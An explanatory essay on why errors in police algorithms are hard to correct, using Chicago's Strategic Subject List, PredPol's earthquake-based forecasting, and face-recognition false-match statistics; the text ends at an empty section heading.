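# The scientific authority of algorithmic predictions in policing, and why their errors are hard to correct

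## What do police algorithms predict, and what counts as an error?

Police forces use statistical software to forecast where crime will occur, score people for their risk of violence, match faces against photographs on file, and flag vehicles, weapons or the sound of gunfire. Each forecast, score, match or alert is an output. Officers may patrol a street, visit a home, stop a car or make an arrest because of an output. Outputs can be wrong, as tips and hunches can, but people may accept a wrong output without checking what supports it because they treat it as a scientific result. The police may also have no routine way to find the mistake or undo it.

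Part of this field is known as predictive policing, which the US National Academies define in *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024) as strategies that use data to predict either the people likely to commit crimes or the places where crimes are likely. In 2013, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, used a broader definition that included methods for working out who committed a past crime. Jillian Snider observes in the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) that this kind of work is more an investigative aid than a forecast. The US Department of Justice wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) that the systems then in use relied mostly on conventional statistics such as regression, which fits a formula to past cases and applies it to new ones.

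### Four kinds of output

- A place forecast projects the recent pattern of recorded incidents forward to estimate which small areas of a map will see more of a given crime over the next hours or days.
- A risk score combines facts from a person's record, such as age at the latest arrest, into a number that ranks how likely that person is to commit or suffer a crime within a set period.
- A face match comes from software that turns a face into a set of numbers (a template), computes a similarity score between that template and each one in a gallery of known faces, and returns either a fixed number of candidates or everyone above a threshold score.
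- An alert comes from a sensor and a rule: plate readers turn a photographed number plate into text and check it against lists of stolen or wanted vehicles, weapon detectors search camera images for shapes that look like guns, and gunshot detectors use microphones to pick out and locate bangs that sound like gunfire.

A face match is a statistical inference about identity, not a forecast. If an officer's search matches a man in a shop's camera footage to a driving-licence photograph, the match is already either right or wrong. Plate readers and gunshot detectors also make inferences about existing facts. A plate reader can misread a character, and a gunshot detector can register a firework as a gunshot. In principle, someone can check such outputs the same day.

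Errors in forecasts and risk scores are harder to detect. If a model gives a person a 30% chance of involvement in a shooting and nothing happens, the model may still have been right, because seven in ten people with that score should not be involved in one. A probability is wrong if it doesn't match how often the event happens across many similar cases. It is also faulty if it rests on false facts about the person, whatever happens next. Police may not need a forecast to be true. *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), a study of burglary forecasting in Germany and Switzerland, found that most approaches aim for predictions just accurate enough to direct patrols.

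### From an arrest record to a police decision

Chicago's Strategic Subject List shows how an arrest can become a risk score. From 2012, the Chicago police used a series of models to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, within the next 18 months. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes the process. An officer arrested someone, and the arrest went into the police database. The department removed names and sent the data to researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology, who computed a score for everyone arrested in the previous four years. The department then put the names back and posted the scores on an internal dashboard open to all its personnel. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score.

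The records used by the model contained errors. The inspectors found missing ages at latest arrest, criminal activity dated after the person's death, and people with more weapons incidents in a four-year window than in the ten-year window. These errors affected a small percentage of the people on the list. But the model gave younger people higher scores, so a missing age could change a score considerably.

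The choice of target did more damage, in my reading of the inspectors' evidence the most, because cleaner records would not have repaired it.

A high score could mean a likely gunman or a likely victim, and officers could not tell which from the score alone. The system also used arrests as a proxy for offences, and an arrest still counted towards the score if prosecutors dropped the charges or a court acquitted the person. Only arrested people had the identifying number that the system required, so someone arrested over a minor driving offence could receive a score while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not.

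The next stage is the model, the formula that turns records into a number. Version 5 counted narcotics arrests and gang affiliation and version 6 dropped both, so a person's standing could change between versions even if nothing in their life had. A flaw in the model also affects everyone the model scores at once. Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, call this "wholesale bias", in contrast to the "retail bias" of one official. In their invented example, a caseworker with an odd prejudice affects about 3,000 people a year, while the same prejudice in software that 300 caseworkers must use affects up to 900,000.

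A score leads to action only once someone sets a threshold, the value that triggers a response. The sixth version of Chicago's model sorted people into risk tiers, and the boundary between two tiers works as a threshold. In face recognition, raising the required similarity returns fewer wrong people but also misses more of the right ones, so a miss rate needs to be read together with a false positive rate. The Department of Justice reports that in 2024 algorithms commonly missed under 1% of true matches at a false positive rate of 3 in 1,000. Those figures come from tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mostly on well-lit images of people close to the camera, and can't be assumed to hold for a blurred still from a shop's ceiling camera. False matches also become more likely as the database grows, because a larger one holds more lookalikes. A search can return a plausible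 suspect even when the true offender is not in the database.

Police then have to interpret the output. One Chicago district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer told the inspectors that all of them were gang members. But the department's own data confirmed gang membership for only 16.3%. The only training material for commanders described version 3 of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training.

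Finally, the action police take can be wrong even when the score is sound. Chicago used the scores to help choose people for visits that offered social services. District commanders may also have used them as one of ten possible criteria for a programme of enhanced prosecution. Even the service visits could expose people to harsher charging decisions after a later arrest.

People can break this chain. Egbert and Leese describe a Swiss officer in 2016 who ran PRECOBS, a program that flags areas where a burglary is likely to lead to another within 72 hours. He checked the data behind each alert and rejected one because the break-in looked like the result of relationship troubles rather than the work of a professional who might return. This decision not to follow an output was an override. He could make it because he had access to the underlying records and knew what the theory behind the alert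 assumed.

### The vocabulary of error

The standard terms come from a table that compares what the system flagged with what was true. In an invented example, a model scores 1,000 people and flags 50 as likely to be involved in a shooting.

| | Involved in a shooting | Not involved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10 (true positives) | 40 (false positives) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 940 (true negatives) | 950 |
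| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a person, place or object that the system wrongly flags. A false negative is one that it should have flagged but did not. The base rate is how common the predicted thing is in the population police score or search, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged, here 10 in 50, or 20%. It depends heavily on the base rate as well as on the quality of the model.

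A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the cases it scores at 30% should turn out positive. The table cannot show calibration because it records whether a case was flagged, but not its predicted probability. A well-calibrated model can still produce many false positives if the police set the threshold low, so a vendor's claim of good calibration is not enough to work out how many people officers will visit for no reason.

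### Recorded crime is a substitute for crime

Filling in such a table requires knowing what really happened, which police data show only in part. A crime enters the records when a victim or witness reports it, or an officer comes across it, and someone writes it down. In *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated from its national survey of victims that police heard about almost half of violent victimisations in 2024. They heard about 73% of robberies, 69% of aggravated assaults, 40% of simple assaults, and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. A model trained on police records therefore has much less complete data on rape than on robbery.

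The two sources can also disagree about how much crime has changed. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which compiles police records, reports that violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that the rate of violent crime, excluding simple assault, fell by 25%. Part of the gap arises because a survey of victims cannot count homicides. But there is also a large gap for aggravated assault alone, which fell by 31% in the survey and 7.2% in the police figures, according to CBS News (*Violent crime victimization fell 25% in 2025 over prior year*).

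The survey is also imperfect. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, points out that only about 49% of the people selected in 2024 responded, compared with close to 90% in 1993, and that the published margins of error don't include any bias this causes. Both measures are therefore estimates, and neither can be treated as the truth when checking a forecast.

Unreported crimes put some forecasts in the wrong cell of the table. If a model flags a street and a burglary happens there, but the victim never calls the police, the correct forecast is counted as a false positive. An unreported assault on an unflagged street leaves a missed crime counted as a true negative. Arrests are an even less direct measure of crime, because they depend on where officers go and whom they choose to stop. More patrols in one place can also produce more records there, which can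 then feed into the next forecast.

### Errors that nobody corrects

Every forecasting system produces some false positives, and a false positive is not a scandal in itself. Uncorrectable errors are the narrower set that an institution's ordinary procedures fail to detect, trace or reverse, though someone could correct them in principle. They take three forms, and each has an example in Chicago.

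Errors in a model can go undetected when nobody tests it. The Chicago police hired RAND to evaluate their model, but when RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5.

People can sometimes tell that something is wrong but cannot find its cause or follow its effects. As late as August 2019, the department had not received the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology, so it could not have rerun a doubtful score on its own. It also did not know who had received the scores. Staff told the Chicago Office of Inspector General that no outside agency had access to them, but the county sheriff's office, the state's attorney and the mayor's office had all received some.

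Known errors can also go uncorrected. The model still counted an arrest as an offence after a court had acquitted the person, even though the acquittal was on public record. The scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, regardless of what happened in people's lives. From March 2015, officers also copied scores into arrest reports, which a later correction on the dashboard would not update.

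### What police use in 2026

Face recognition and plate readers are now ordinary police equipment in the United States. The Department of Justice found in 2024 that federal, state and local agencies use face recognition widely, although some cities ban it. It also found that almost all large local forces run plate readers, which together collect billions of records a year. Police also still forecast where crime will occur, under newer names. Dallas, Newark, New Orleans and other cities have adopted Data-Informed Community Engagement, which maps features of the environment linked to crime and combines the map with local consultation. FedScoop reported in *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* that the Justice Department's list of AI uses grew by 31% in a year and includes predictive models and surveillance technologies.

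Most of the best-known early systems are no longer used. Los Angeles dropped PredPol, which forecast where crime would occur using a method modelled on earthquake aftershocks, in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, wound down in 2023, and its engineers and patents went to SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detectors. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS, which Adensamer and Klausner cite as a case of disappointing or inconclusive results. Many American programmes that scored individuals had halted by the end of the 2010s because of doubts about effectiveness, bias and civil rights. Related tools that estimate a person's risk of becoming a victim of child abuse or gender-based violence are still in use.

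Chicago shut down its own programme on 1 November 2019. Almost three months later, the inspectors were still recommending that the department delete the scores from its databases, tell its commanders that the models had ended, and make sure outside agencies could no longer see the results.

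## Why are statistical predictions treated as scientific findings?

Scientific authority is the standing an output has because it appears to come from a scientific method. A Chicago officer who came across an old risk score could read it without knowing how it was computed or whether anyone still vouched for it. A method can gain scientific authority through good test results, but in policing much of that authority has come from the position of officials whom the public distrusts, the way companies sell software, commercial secrecy, and the habits of judges.

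### Numbers as protection for officials

In his influential book *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argues that much of the pressure on governments to adopt measurement came from politics and administration, though its adoption is commonly attributed to the success of measurement in physics and chemistry. An unelected official who decides by judgment can be accused of favouritism. If she applies a rule or a calculation, she can answer that anybody else would have reached the same result, so the decision at least looks fair. In a profile titled *Theodore Porter* on the University of California, Los Angeles website, Porter describes quantitative objectivity as "the use of rules to confine and tame the personal and subjective".

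Experts who are sure of their own standing may resist such rules. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) quotes the book's example of nineteenth-century British actuaries, who insisted that a sound life insurer depended on "judgment and discretion". They warned that if the state imposed uniform rules of calculation, the result might be "uniform errors". The actuaries had a motive to say this, since they were defending their own freedom to decide, but the warning applies to any shared formula. Adensamer and Klausner call the same problem wholesale bias.

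Porter's account fits police forces well, because critics often accuse them of acting arbitrarily. In 2011 the criminologist David Weisburd and the former police chief Peter Neyroud wrote that advancing science in policing was "essential if police are to retain public support and legitimacy". Wang (2017) quotes this in *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops* as evidence of a rebranding. In her view, statistics make a patrol decision look neutral and draw attention away from the individual officer, while officers following the crime data go to the same poor neighbourhoods as before.

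PredPol's co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham said that relying on times and places, and leaving out personal details, could reduce any bias officers had about a suspect's race or class. Ugwudike, in *Algorithms, policing, and race*, calls one version of this belief the "scientific neutrality fallacy", the assumption that a prediction must be objective because a computer expressed it as a number. Removing race from the inputs does not help much if the remaining records reflect biased arrests.

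Brantingham is right that a rule can restrain a prejudiced officer. Whether it does depends on what the rule contains, so someone has to be able to examine it. Porter's official is protected from accusations of favouritism because others can repeat her calculation. An official who relies on a secret formula gets much the same protection, even though nobody can repeat the calculation.

### Why a police captain might use a forecast

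Some reasons for accepting a prediction have little to do with its accuracy. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens ask why a police captain would send officers where a computer system indicates. They list seven possible answers, which they call a prediction's credentials. These are hypotheses, not survey results, but PredPol's history and the routine of a police station provide an example of each.

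- Persuasion: the prediction, or its presentation, is convincing. PredPol marked its forecasts as red boxes on a map, 500 feet along each side, and a sharp edge suggests exact knowledge even if the estimate behind it is rough.
- Deference: the situation requires the user to go along with the predictor. A patrol officer who gets the map from a supervisor at the start of a shift has in effect received an order.
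- Reputation: the predictor has impressive expertise. University researchers developed PredPol's method, and few captains could argue with them about statistics.
- Wishful thinking: the user would like the prediction to be right. PredPol's website linked trials of the software to falls in crime of around 20%, which is welcome news to a chief who has to cut crime without hiring anyone.
- Herd instinct: others already rely on it. PredPol offered a 50% discount to departments that agreed to serve as "showcase cities" and supply testimonials. Alhambra, near Los Angeles, bought the software for $27,500 in 2012 under a contract that also obliged it to introduce PredPol to other agencies.
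- Availability: any prediction would help, and this one is to hand. The captain must send the night's patrols somewhere.
- Process design: the procedure has a slot for the prediction. PredPol's platform used the GPS trackers in police cars to keep a box red until a patrol arrived, then turn it blue, and finally green once the officer had stayed long enough.

A good reputation can be evidence of accuracy if the expert earned it on the same kind of problem. The other six give the captain almost no evidence of whether the forecast is right. King and Mertens don't find this odd. When people must act under great uncertainty, they mostly ask whether to use a prediction, and are content if it is plausible enough to raise no immediate objection.

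Better evidence may therefore not be enough to fix the problem. Proof that a forecast is inaccurate may make it less persuasive and damage its maker's reputation, but it doesn't change the forecast's place in the procedure or the supervisor's order. A department could stop believing its forecasts and still patrol the boxes. Experiments are needed to find out how much each credential on the list matters to officers.

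### PredPol and the earthquake model

PredPol began in 2010, when two entrepreneurs in Santa Cruz approached the anthropologist Brantingham and the mathematician George Mohler about turning their publicly funded research into a business. The software went on sale in 2012 with the slogan "More Than A Hotspot Tool". Police had used hotspot maps, which show where past crimes have clustered, since the early 1990s. PredPol claimed to do better by borrowing a method from the study of earthquakes. Zach Friend, a crime analyst with the Santa Cruz police who became a lobbyist for the company, said in a 2013 television interview that "it kind of sounds like fiction, but it's more like science fact".

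The idea behind the method is that one burglary can lead to another. Burglars told researchers that they went back to houses that had been easy to enter, especially if they had not been able to carry everything the first time, and they also worked through the surrounding streets. An earthquake similarly sets off aftershocks, which can set off more. Benbouzid, in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation*, gives the formula that both fields use:

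λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of events at map position (x, y) and time t. The first term, μ, is the background rate, which depends only on the place. The second term adds a contribution g for every earlier event i. This contribution depends on how far away the event was, how long ago it happened and, for an earthquake, its magnitude M. Statisticians call g the contagion kernel.

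Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square has a background rate of 0.010 burglaries a day. A burglary there yesterday adds 0.004 and one last week adds 0.001, so today's rate is 0.015. That is 50% above the background rate, but there would still be no burglary on about 985 of every 1,000 such days. If recent burglaries added almost nothing to the rate, the formula would rank the squares in almost the same order as an ordinary hotspot map.

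The computer estimates both parts from the data. It first calculates how likely each event is to belong to the background or to follow from a particular earlier event. It then uses those probabilities to update the curves for μ and g, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. Nobody has to assume in advance how quickly contagion fades. This flexibility is attractive, but it doesn't guarantee that the formula has found a real mechanism. A second burglary may happen because the first burglar returned, or because a new gap in a fence has made the whole street easier to burgle for a month.

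In *Machine Demons*, Pardo-Guerra (2026) describes a general confusion in the social sciences, in which users of a model interpret a correlation as a force that produces the outcome. As early as 1835, the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet saw how little crime figures changed from year to year and took this as a sign of something like mechanical laws.

Benbouzid, a sociologist, wanted to know how well PredPol's method worked on crime, but the company kept its code secret, so he went to David Marsan, the French seismologist whose published method the PredPol researchers had adapted. Marsan ran the method on public crime data from Chicago, which the PredPol team had used in a paper. In his best model, contagion contributed only 1.7% to explaining future crimes. He concluded there were good reasons to doubt that such models could predict crime better than simple hotspot maps.

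Marsan also worried about the method's assumption that the process stays the same over time, because burglaries in Chicago followed a different pattern in 2015 than in 2014. Unlike earthquakes, burglars can react to predictions. He thought they might have changed how they worked, perhaps even in response to patrols that followed a forecast.

Marsan sent his analysis to Mohler in September 2015, and Mohler acknowledged the difficulties in his reply. He wrote that the share of crime due to contagion ranged from 0 to 0.5 depending on the city and type of crime, and that proper testing on fresh data might well favour a simpler model. He also suggested that Marsan's version, which had more than 30 parameters, might be fitting noise in the data. His own team had let the background rate change over time to deal with shifting patterns, and he called separating true contagion from outside changes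 "a somewhat open problem".

The exchange does not refute PredPol. Marsan spent two or three weeks on data from one city, using a similar method rather than the commercial product, and he told Benbouzid that the PredPol researchers had done honest work. But Mohler's range undermines the slogan more than Marsan's 1.7% does. If contagion can account for anything from none to half of the crime, some buyers were getting little more than a hotspot map. A police force could only find out whether it was one of them by testing the method in its own area, for each type of crime.

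Marsan and Mohler were both doing science, but with different aims. Marsan uses the formula to learn how one earthquake triggers another, and he would have wanted to ask the Chicago police what had changed between 2014 and 2015. Mohler's team compared the model with rival software by counting how many crimes fell inside a given number of flagged squares. That is a sensible test for a tool that directs patrols, but a customer might infer from the comparison with earthquakes that someone had discovered how crime spreads, which the test does not show.

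The comparison is also strange because seismologists are cautious about forecasting. Marsan said that short-term predictions of earthquakes rarely succeed, citing Parkfield, a Californian village where scientists expected an earthquake in 1988 that came in 2004. Benbouzid thinks they are cautious because of the consequences of mistakes. A false alarm can force a city to evacuate, and scientists can be held responsible for deaths if they miss an earthquake. Nobody is embarrassed when police patrol a red box for half an hour and nothing happens. Sean Malinowski, the Los Angeles captain who first tried PredPol, told Benbouzid: "If honestly done, there are no bad predictions in crime control."

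It was hard to say what would count as a bad prediction. Wang found that PredPol's supporters counted it as a success when officers caught burglars in a flagged area, and also when crime went down. One article linked from the company's website reported that burglaries in Santa Cruz had fallen by 27% between July 2010 and July 2011, after the software was introduced. But crime had been falling across the country since the mid-1990s, and a single city's figures vary from year to year, so the software may not have caused the drop.

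Stronger evidence came from two randomised trials that the developers published in 2015. The company claimed that patrols were twice as effective in its boxes as in hotspots chosen by analysts, even if officers spent only 5% of their available time there. Benbouzid accepts that the trials were serious work, but objects that they measured only very short-term effects and that cities using the product did not routinely run their own trials. Wang wrote in 2017 that no disinterested third party had ever confirmed the company's claim of "scientifically proven field results". A randomised trial by the seller is much stronger evidence than a testimonial, but it covers only particular places and months, and a police chief elsewhere would need some reason to expect the same result.

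### Secrecy and the view from nowhere

Marsan could check the method because the researchers had published it and Chicago had published its crime data. Often neither the method nor the data is public. *Public Trust, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Use of Algorithms in Criminal Justice* lists several reasons a system may be opaque: it may be too complex to follow, the person looking at it may lack the training, or its owner may protect the code as a trade secret. Officials may also fail to disclose what part an output played in a decision, which leaves even a defendant who understands the software with nothing to challenge.

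The best-known dispute over secrecy comes from sentencing. A Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, before sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison on a charge of eluding the police. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not test the score's accuracy because its method was a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, leaving the method secret.

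Publishing PredPol's code would not have been enough to reveal the important choices in its method. Benbouzid argues that these stayed hidden until someone who knew the method ran it on real data and asked why the results changed. Disclosure makes such a check possible, but someone with the skill and time still has to do it.

Jeffrey Vagle, a law professor at Georgia State University, takes the argument about secrecy further in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (2026). He argues that AI tools can produce ignorance while appearing to supply knowledge. Agnotology is the study of how people deliberately create ignorance. Vagle starts from the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between the inside of a technology and the surroundings in which it has to work. People need to know about both to judge a tool.

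Vendors don't show police how their tools work, so police have to trust the company's judgment that the product is safe and reliable. Less obviously, a tool that offers one "best" answer also cuts investigators off from outside knowledge, because it saves them a search that might have turned up evidence against that answer. Vagle calls knowledge of this kind "sealed". Users then take the answer for a "view from nowhere", an impartial reading of all the data, although designers made choices at every stage. When the answer is wrong, the department can blame the software, which cannot be held to account.

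Some of this evidence applies poorly to policing tools. Vagle relies partly on research about chatbots, which write fluent prose and tend to agree with their users. A face search that returns a page of candidates with similarity scores shows officers more of the uncertainty, provided they look at the whole page. The charge of deliberate ignorance is also more apt for a vendor that hides its code than for an officer who simply stops looking.

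Vagle's main example suggests that some errors can be found without seeing inside the software. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman, spent five months in jail after a face match linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Vagle says an ordinary investigation would have shown that she was in Tennessee at the time. The software's opacity does more harm later, when a department wants to know why a match failed and whether other matches have the same fault.

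### Courts and the expert officer

Someone in court should ask what supports an algorithm's output, but American judges have long trusted police expertise. Lvovsky's *Rethinking Police Expertise* describes how this trust developed. As late as 1948, the Supreme Court described officers as engaged in the "competitive enterprise of ferreting out crime", which was a reason to watch them closely. In the 1950s, judges began accepting officers as expert witnesses on matters within their professional experience, and reforming police chiefs promoted the officer as a trained professional. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the Supreme Court lowered the standard for stopping someone on the street, in deference to the judgment of experienced officers. Anthony Amsterdam, a lawyer for the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, had warned the court about the "mysticism of police expertise".

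Courts have since approved searches based on an officer's claimed ability to smell unlit marijuana or to recognise drugs by feeling a suspect's pocket. Lvovsky points out that the credentials often have little to do with the legal question. An officer's skill at catching drug dealers does not show that a particular search was lawful. Deference also appeals to judges for practical reasons, because it simplifies their analysis and reduces the number of challenges they hear.

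Lvovsky writes about human skill, but her account could be extended to software. An officer might tell a judge that, based on her training and experience, a match was reliable. The judge could then defer to the officer, who had deferred to the software, without anyone having asked how often the software is wrong.

In the same article, Lvovsky thinks courts should treat police expertise in general as a technology, meaning something that adds to the power of the police and may therefore call for more oversight, as a location tracker or an algorithm does. Courts have sometimes taken this approach in cases about coerced confessions, counting an interrogator's skill against the police because a skilled interrogator is more likely to overbear a suspect's will. A judge who took this view would not be reassured by a system's sophistication.

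### When deference would be justified

Decades of research in psychology give statistical methods a serious claim to deference. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions by experts, who judged the facts of each case, with predictions from a formula or table that combined the facts in a fixed way. He reviewed about twenty studies, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

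*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those made by formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They clearly beat the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly lost in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The formulas kept their advantage even when the experts had more experience.

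Formulas have the advantage of giving the same fact the same weight every time, while a person may be tired or still thinking about the previous case. So an officer who says "I know these streets better than any computer" may well be mistaken.

But this research is not evidence for any particular police product. In those studies, researchers could compare each prediction with what happened, such as a patient's diagnosis or a student's grades. Police often have only recorded crime to compare with, and Chicago did not evaluate several versions of its model. Meehl also compared statistical methods with human judgment, whereas a hotspot map is already a statistical method. His results therefore give no reason to prefer a complicated, secret model to a simple map that anyone can check. Marsan's doubts were about this comparison.

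The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority helps explain what an officer gives up by deferring. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than adding one more to weigh. If two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, for example, it makes no sense for them to weigh the decision alongside their original arguments. Raz thought that an authority normally earns this position only if people will act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. He was writing about directives, such as laws, but Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applied similar reasoning to belief, which is closer to the case of an officer who accepts a match as true.

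According to Raz, an authority's decision replaces the reasons the authority was supposed to consider. A burglary forecast already includes last week's break-in, so an officer who raises her estimate because of that break-in is counting it twice. But the forecast does not include the street festival that starts tonight, and a face match does not include a suspect's alibi. Even a highly reliable output gives officers no reason to disregard evidence the system never had.

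In a related example from Meehl, a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but nobody should stick with that prediction after learning that he has just broken his leg. However, people tend to see such exceptions too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that experts who are free to overrule a formula introduce more errors than they correct. An officer's power to override a prediction is therefore not automatically an improvement, but it helps if the exceptions are rare and easy to recognise.

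Raz distinguishes clear mistakes from large ones. If exactly one number in a long column has a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. A total that is off by thousands may look right until someone redoes the addition. Some of Chicago's records were clearly wrong because they showed criminal activity after the person's death. An officer could reject a score based on such a record without understanding the model.

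An officer cannot tell from average accuracy alone when to defer to the software. In an invented example, software and an officer each judge 1,000 pairs of photographs, deciding whether the two photographs in each pair show the same person. In 100 of the pairs, one photograph is badly blurred.

| Correct judgments | Clear pairs (900) | Blurred pairs (100) | All pairs (1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
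| Software | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Officer | 770 | 80 | 850 |
| Software for clear pairs, officer for blurred | 850 | 80 | 930 |

The software is more accurate overall, so an officer who cannot tell which cases are unusual should always follow it. But blurred photographs are easy to recognize, and an officer who follows the software only on clear images gets 30 more pairs right than one who always follows it. The police would need separate results for blurred images to know this, and a vendor's overall figure of 90% does not provide them.

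A force that wants its officers to defer to predictions therefore needs results from testing the version it uses against a simple alternative, on its own kind of task and under local conditions. The results should be broken down by differences an officer can recognise, and someone other than the seller should be able to repeat the test.

How well a system must perform depends on what the police will do with its output. If a forecast sends a patrol to the wrong street, an officer may lose half an hour, so a modest improvement over a hotspot map could be enough. An arrest based on a wrong match can put someone in jail for months, and average accuracy over thousands of searches does not show that a particular match is right.

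## What does a score or a match establish about one person?

A tool can classify most people correctly and still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags. In an invented example, police score 100,000 people, of whom 100 will commit a serious violent offence in the next year. The tool flags 80 of those 100 and 4,995 (5%) of the other 99,900. Of the 5,075 people flagged, only 80, about 1.6%, will commit the offence.

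The general formula for positive predictive value is:

(hit rate × base rate) ÷ (hit rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In this example, the probability that a flag is correct is (0.80 × 0.001) ÷ (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999), or about 0.016. A vendor could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, because it classifies 94,985 of the 100,000 people correctly, but a tool that flagged nobody would be 99.9% accurate by the same measure.

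The tool flags 5% of people who will not offend, but 98.4% of the people it flags will not offend. These figures are easy to confuse, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

The flag is still evidence, because the tool flags 80% of future offenders and only 5% of everyone else. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a person will offend by 16, from 1:999 to about 1:62. If the police used the same tool on a group in which one person in ten would offend, 64% of its flags would be correct. A force therefore cannot test a tool on known offenders and expect the same share of its flags to be correct across a whole city.

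Chicago's scores did much better than this at the top of the list. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (Hung and Yen, 2023) quotes the model's developers as saying that about one in three people with the highest scores would be involved in a shooting or homicide within 18 months. The police department put the risk of being a shooting victim at about 1 in 2,300 for a resident with no arrests in the past four years. The second figure counts only victims, so the two are not quite comparable, but the model had clearly found people at high risk. Still, about two in three of the people with the highest scores would not be involved, and some of the rest would be victims.

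### Searching ten million faces

A face search compares one image with many faces, so even a small error rate can produce several false matches. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. A search of a gallery of ten million people will produce about ten false matches. If the culprit is in the gallery and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, so a candidate picked at random has about a 9% chance of being him. If he is not in the gallery, every candidate is wrong, and the list may look no different.

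This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, that every pair of strangers is equally likely to match, and that the software compares the image with every photograph. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, where f is the false match rate and N is the size of the gallery. Here that chance is over 99.99%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the same model but warns that the model is wrong for some algorithms. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), some products adjust each score based on the rest of the gallery, and others build an index to skip most of the comparisons. Some algorithms keep their false alarm rate stable as the gallery grows.

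One false match per million comparisons is also a lax setting. The Department of Justice reported a false positive rate of 3 per 1,000 searches. To achieve that rate in a gallery of 12 million, software that fits the simple model could make only about one false match in four billion comparisons. The best products are very accurate on good photographs. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported in 2025 that the Japanese company NEC had the best result for a gallery of 12 million mugshots, with an error rate of 0.07%.

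Police have historically run face recognition searches without a score threshold, as NIST explains, so even a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns a full list of candidates. Some products score candidates from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and NIST says that none of these scores can be read as the probability of a match.

### Poor images and unequal error rates

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) shows how good the technology has become. Patrick Grother, who works at NIST, added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches with photographs of him in shadow, in full profile and on a 2021 driving licence all returned the portrait as the top candidate with a high score. Searches with a few harder images failed, including one that did not return the portrait in the top 50.

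Grother concludes that, with exceptions such as twins, a face search will always succeed if the software is recent and among the best, the right person is in the gallery, the gallery photograph is not too old, and the search image is unaltered and reasonably clear. An officer can find out which software she has and see whether an image is blurred, but she usually can't know whether the culprit is in the gallery. That condition matters most for an innocent person on the candidate list.

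Bad lighting and awkward camera angles mainly cause face recognition software to miss the right person, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. If a search returns a fixed number of candidates and misses the culprit, everyone on the list is innocent. Very poor images can also cause false matches directly. Grother shows that a face reduced to 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score against a different person, and that false matches become more common as a face turns away from the camera.

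False positive rates also differ between groups of people, even when the photographs are excellent. NIST ran about 858,000 good-quality photographs against a gallery of about 350,000 people, grouped by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm that NIST highlights, searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. The gallery held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women, so a police force's choice of product matters a great deal. False positives are generally more common for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young. Poor images can widen or narrow these gaps, depending on the algorithm.

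A hypothetical example from NIST shows why a single error rate can mislead when such differences exist. A gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the software confuses two women 100 times as often as two men. A search for someone who is not in the gallery has about a 20% chance of a false match if the person is a woman and a 0.8% chance if the person is a man, even though the gallery holds fewer women.

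### Why one outcome cannot refute a score

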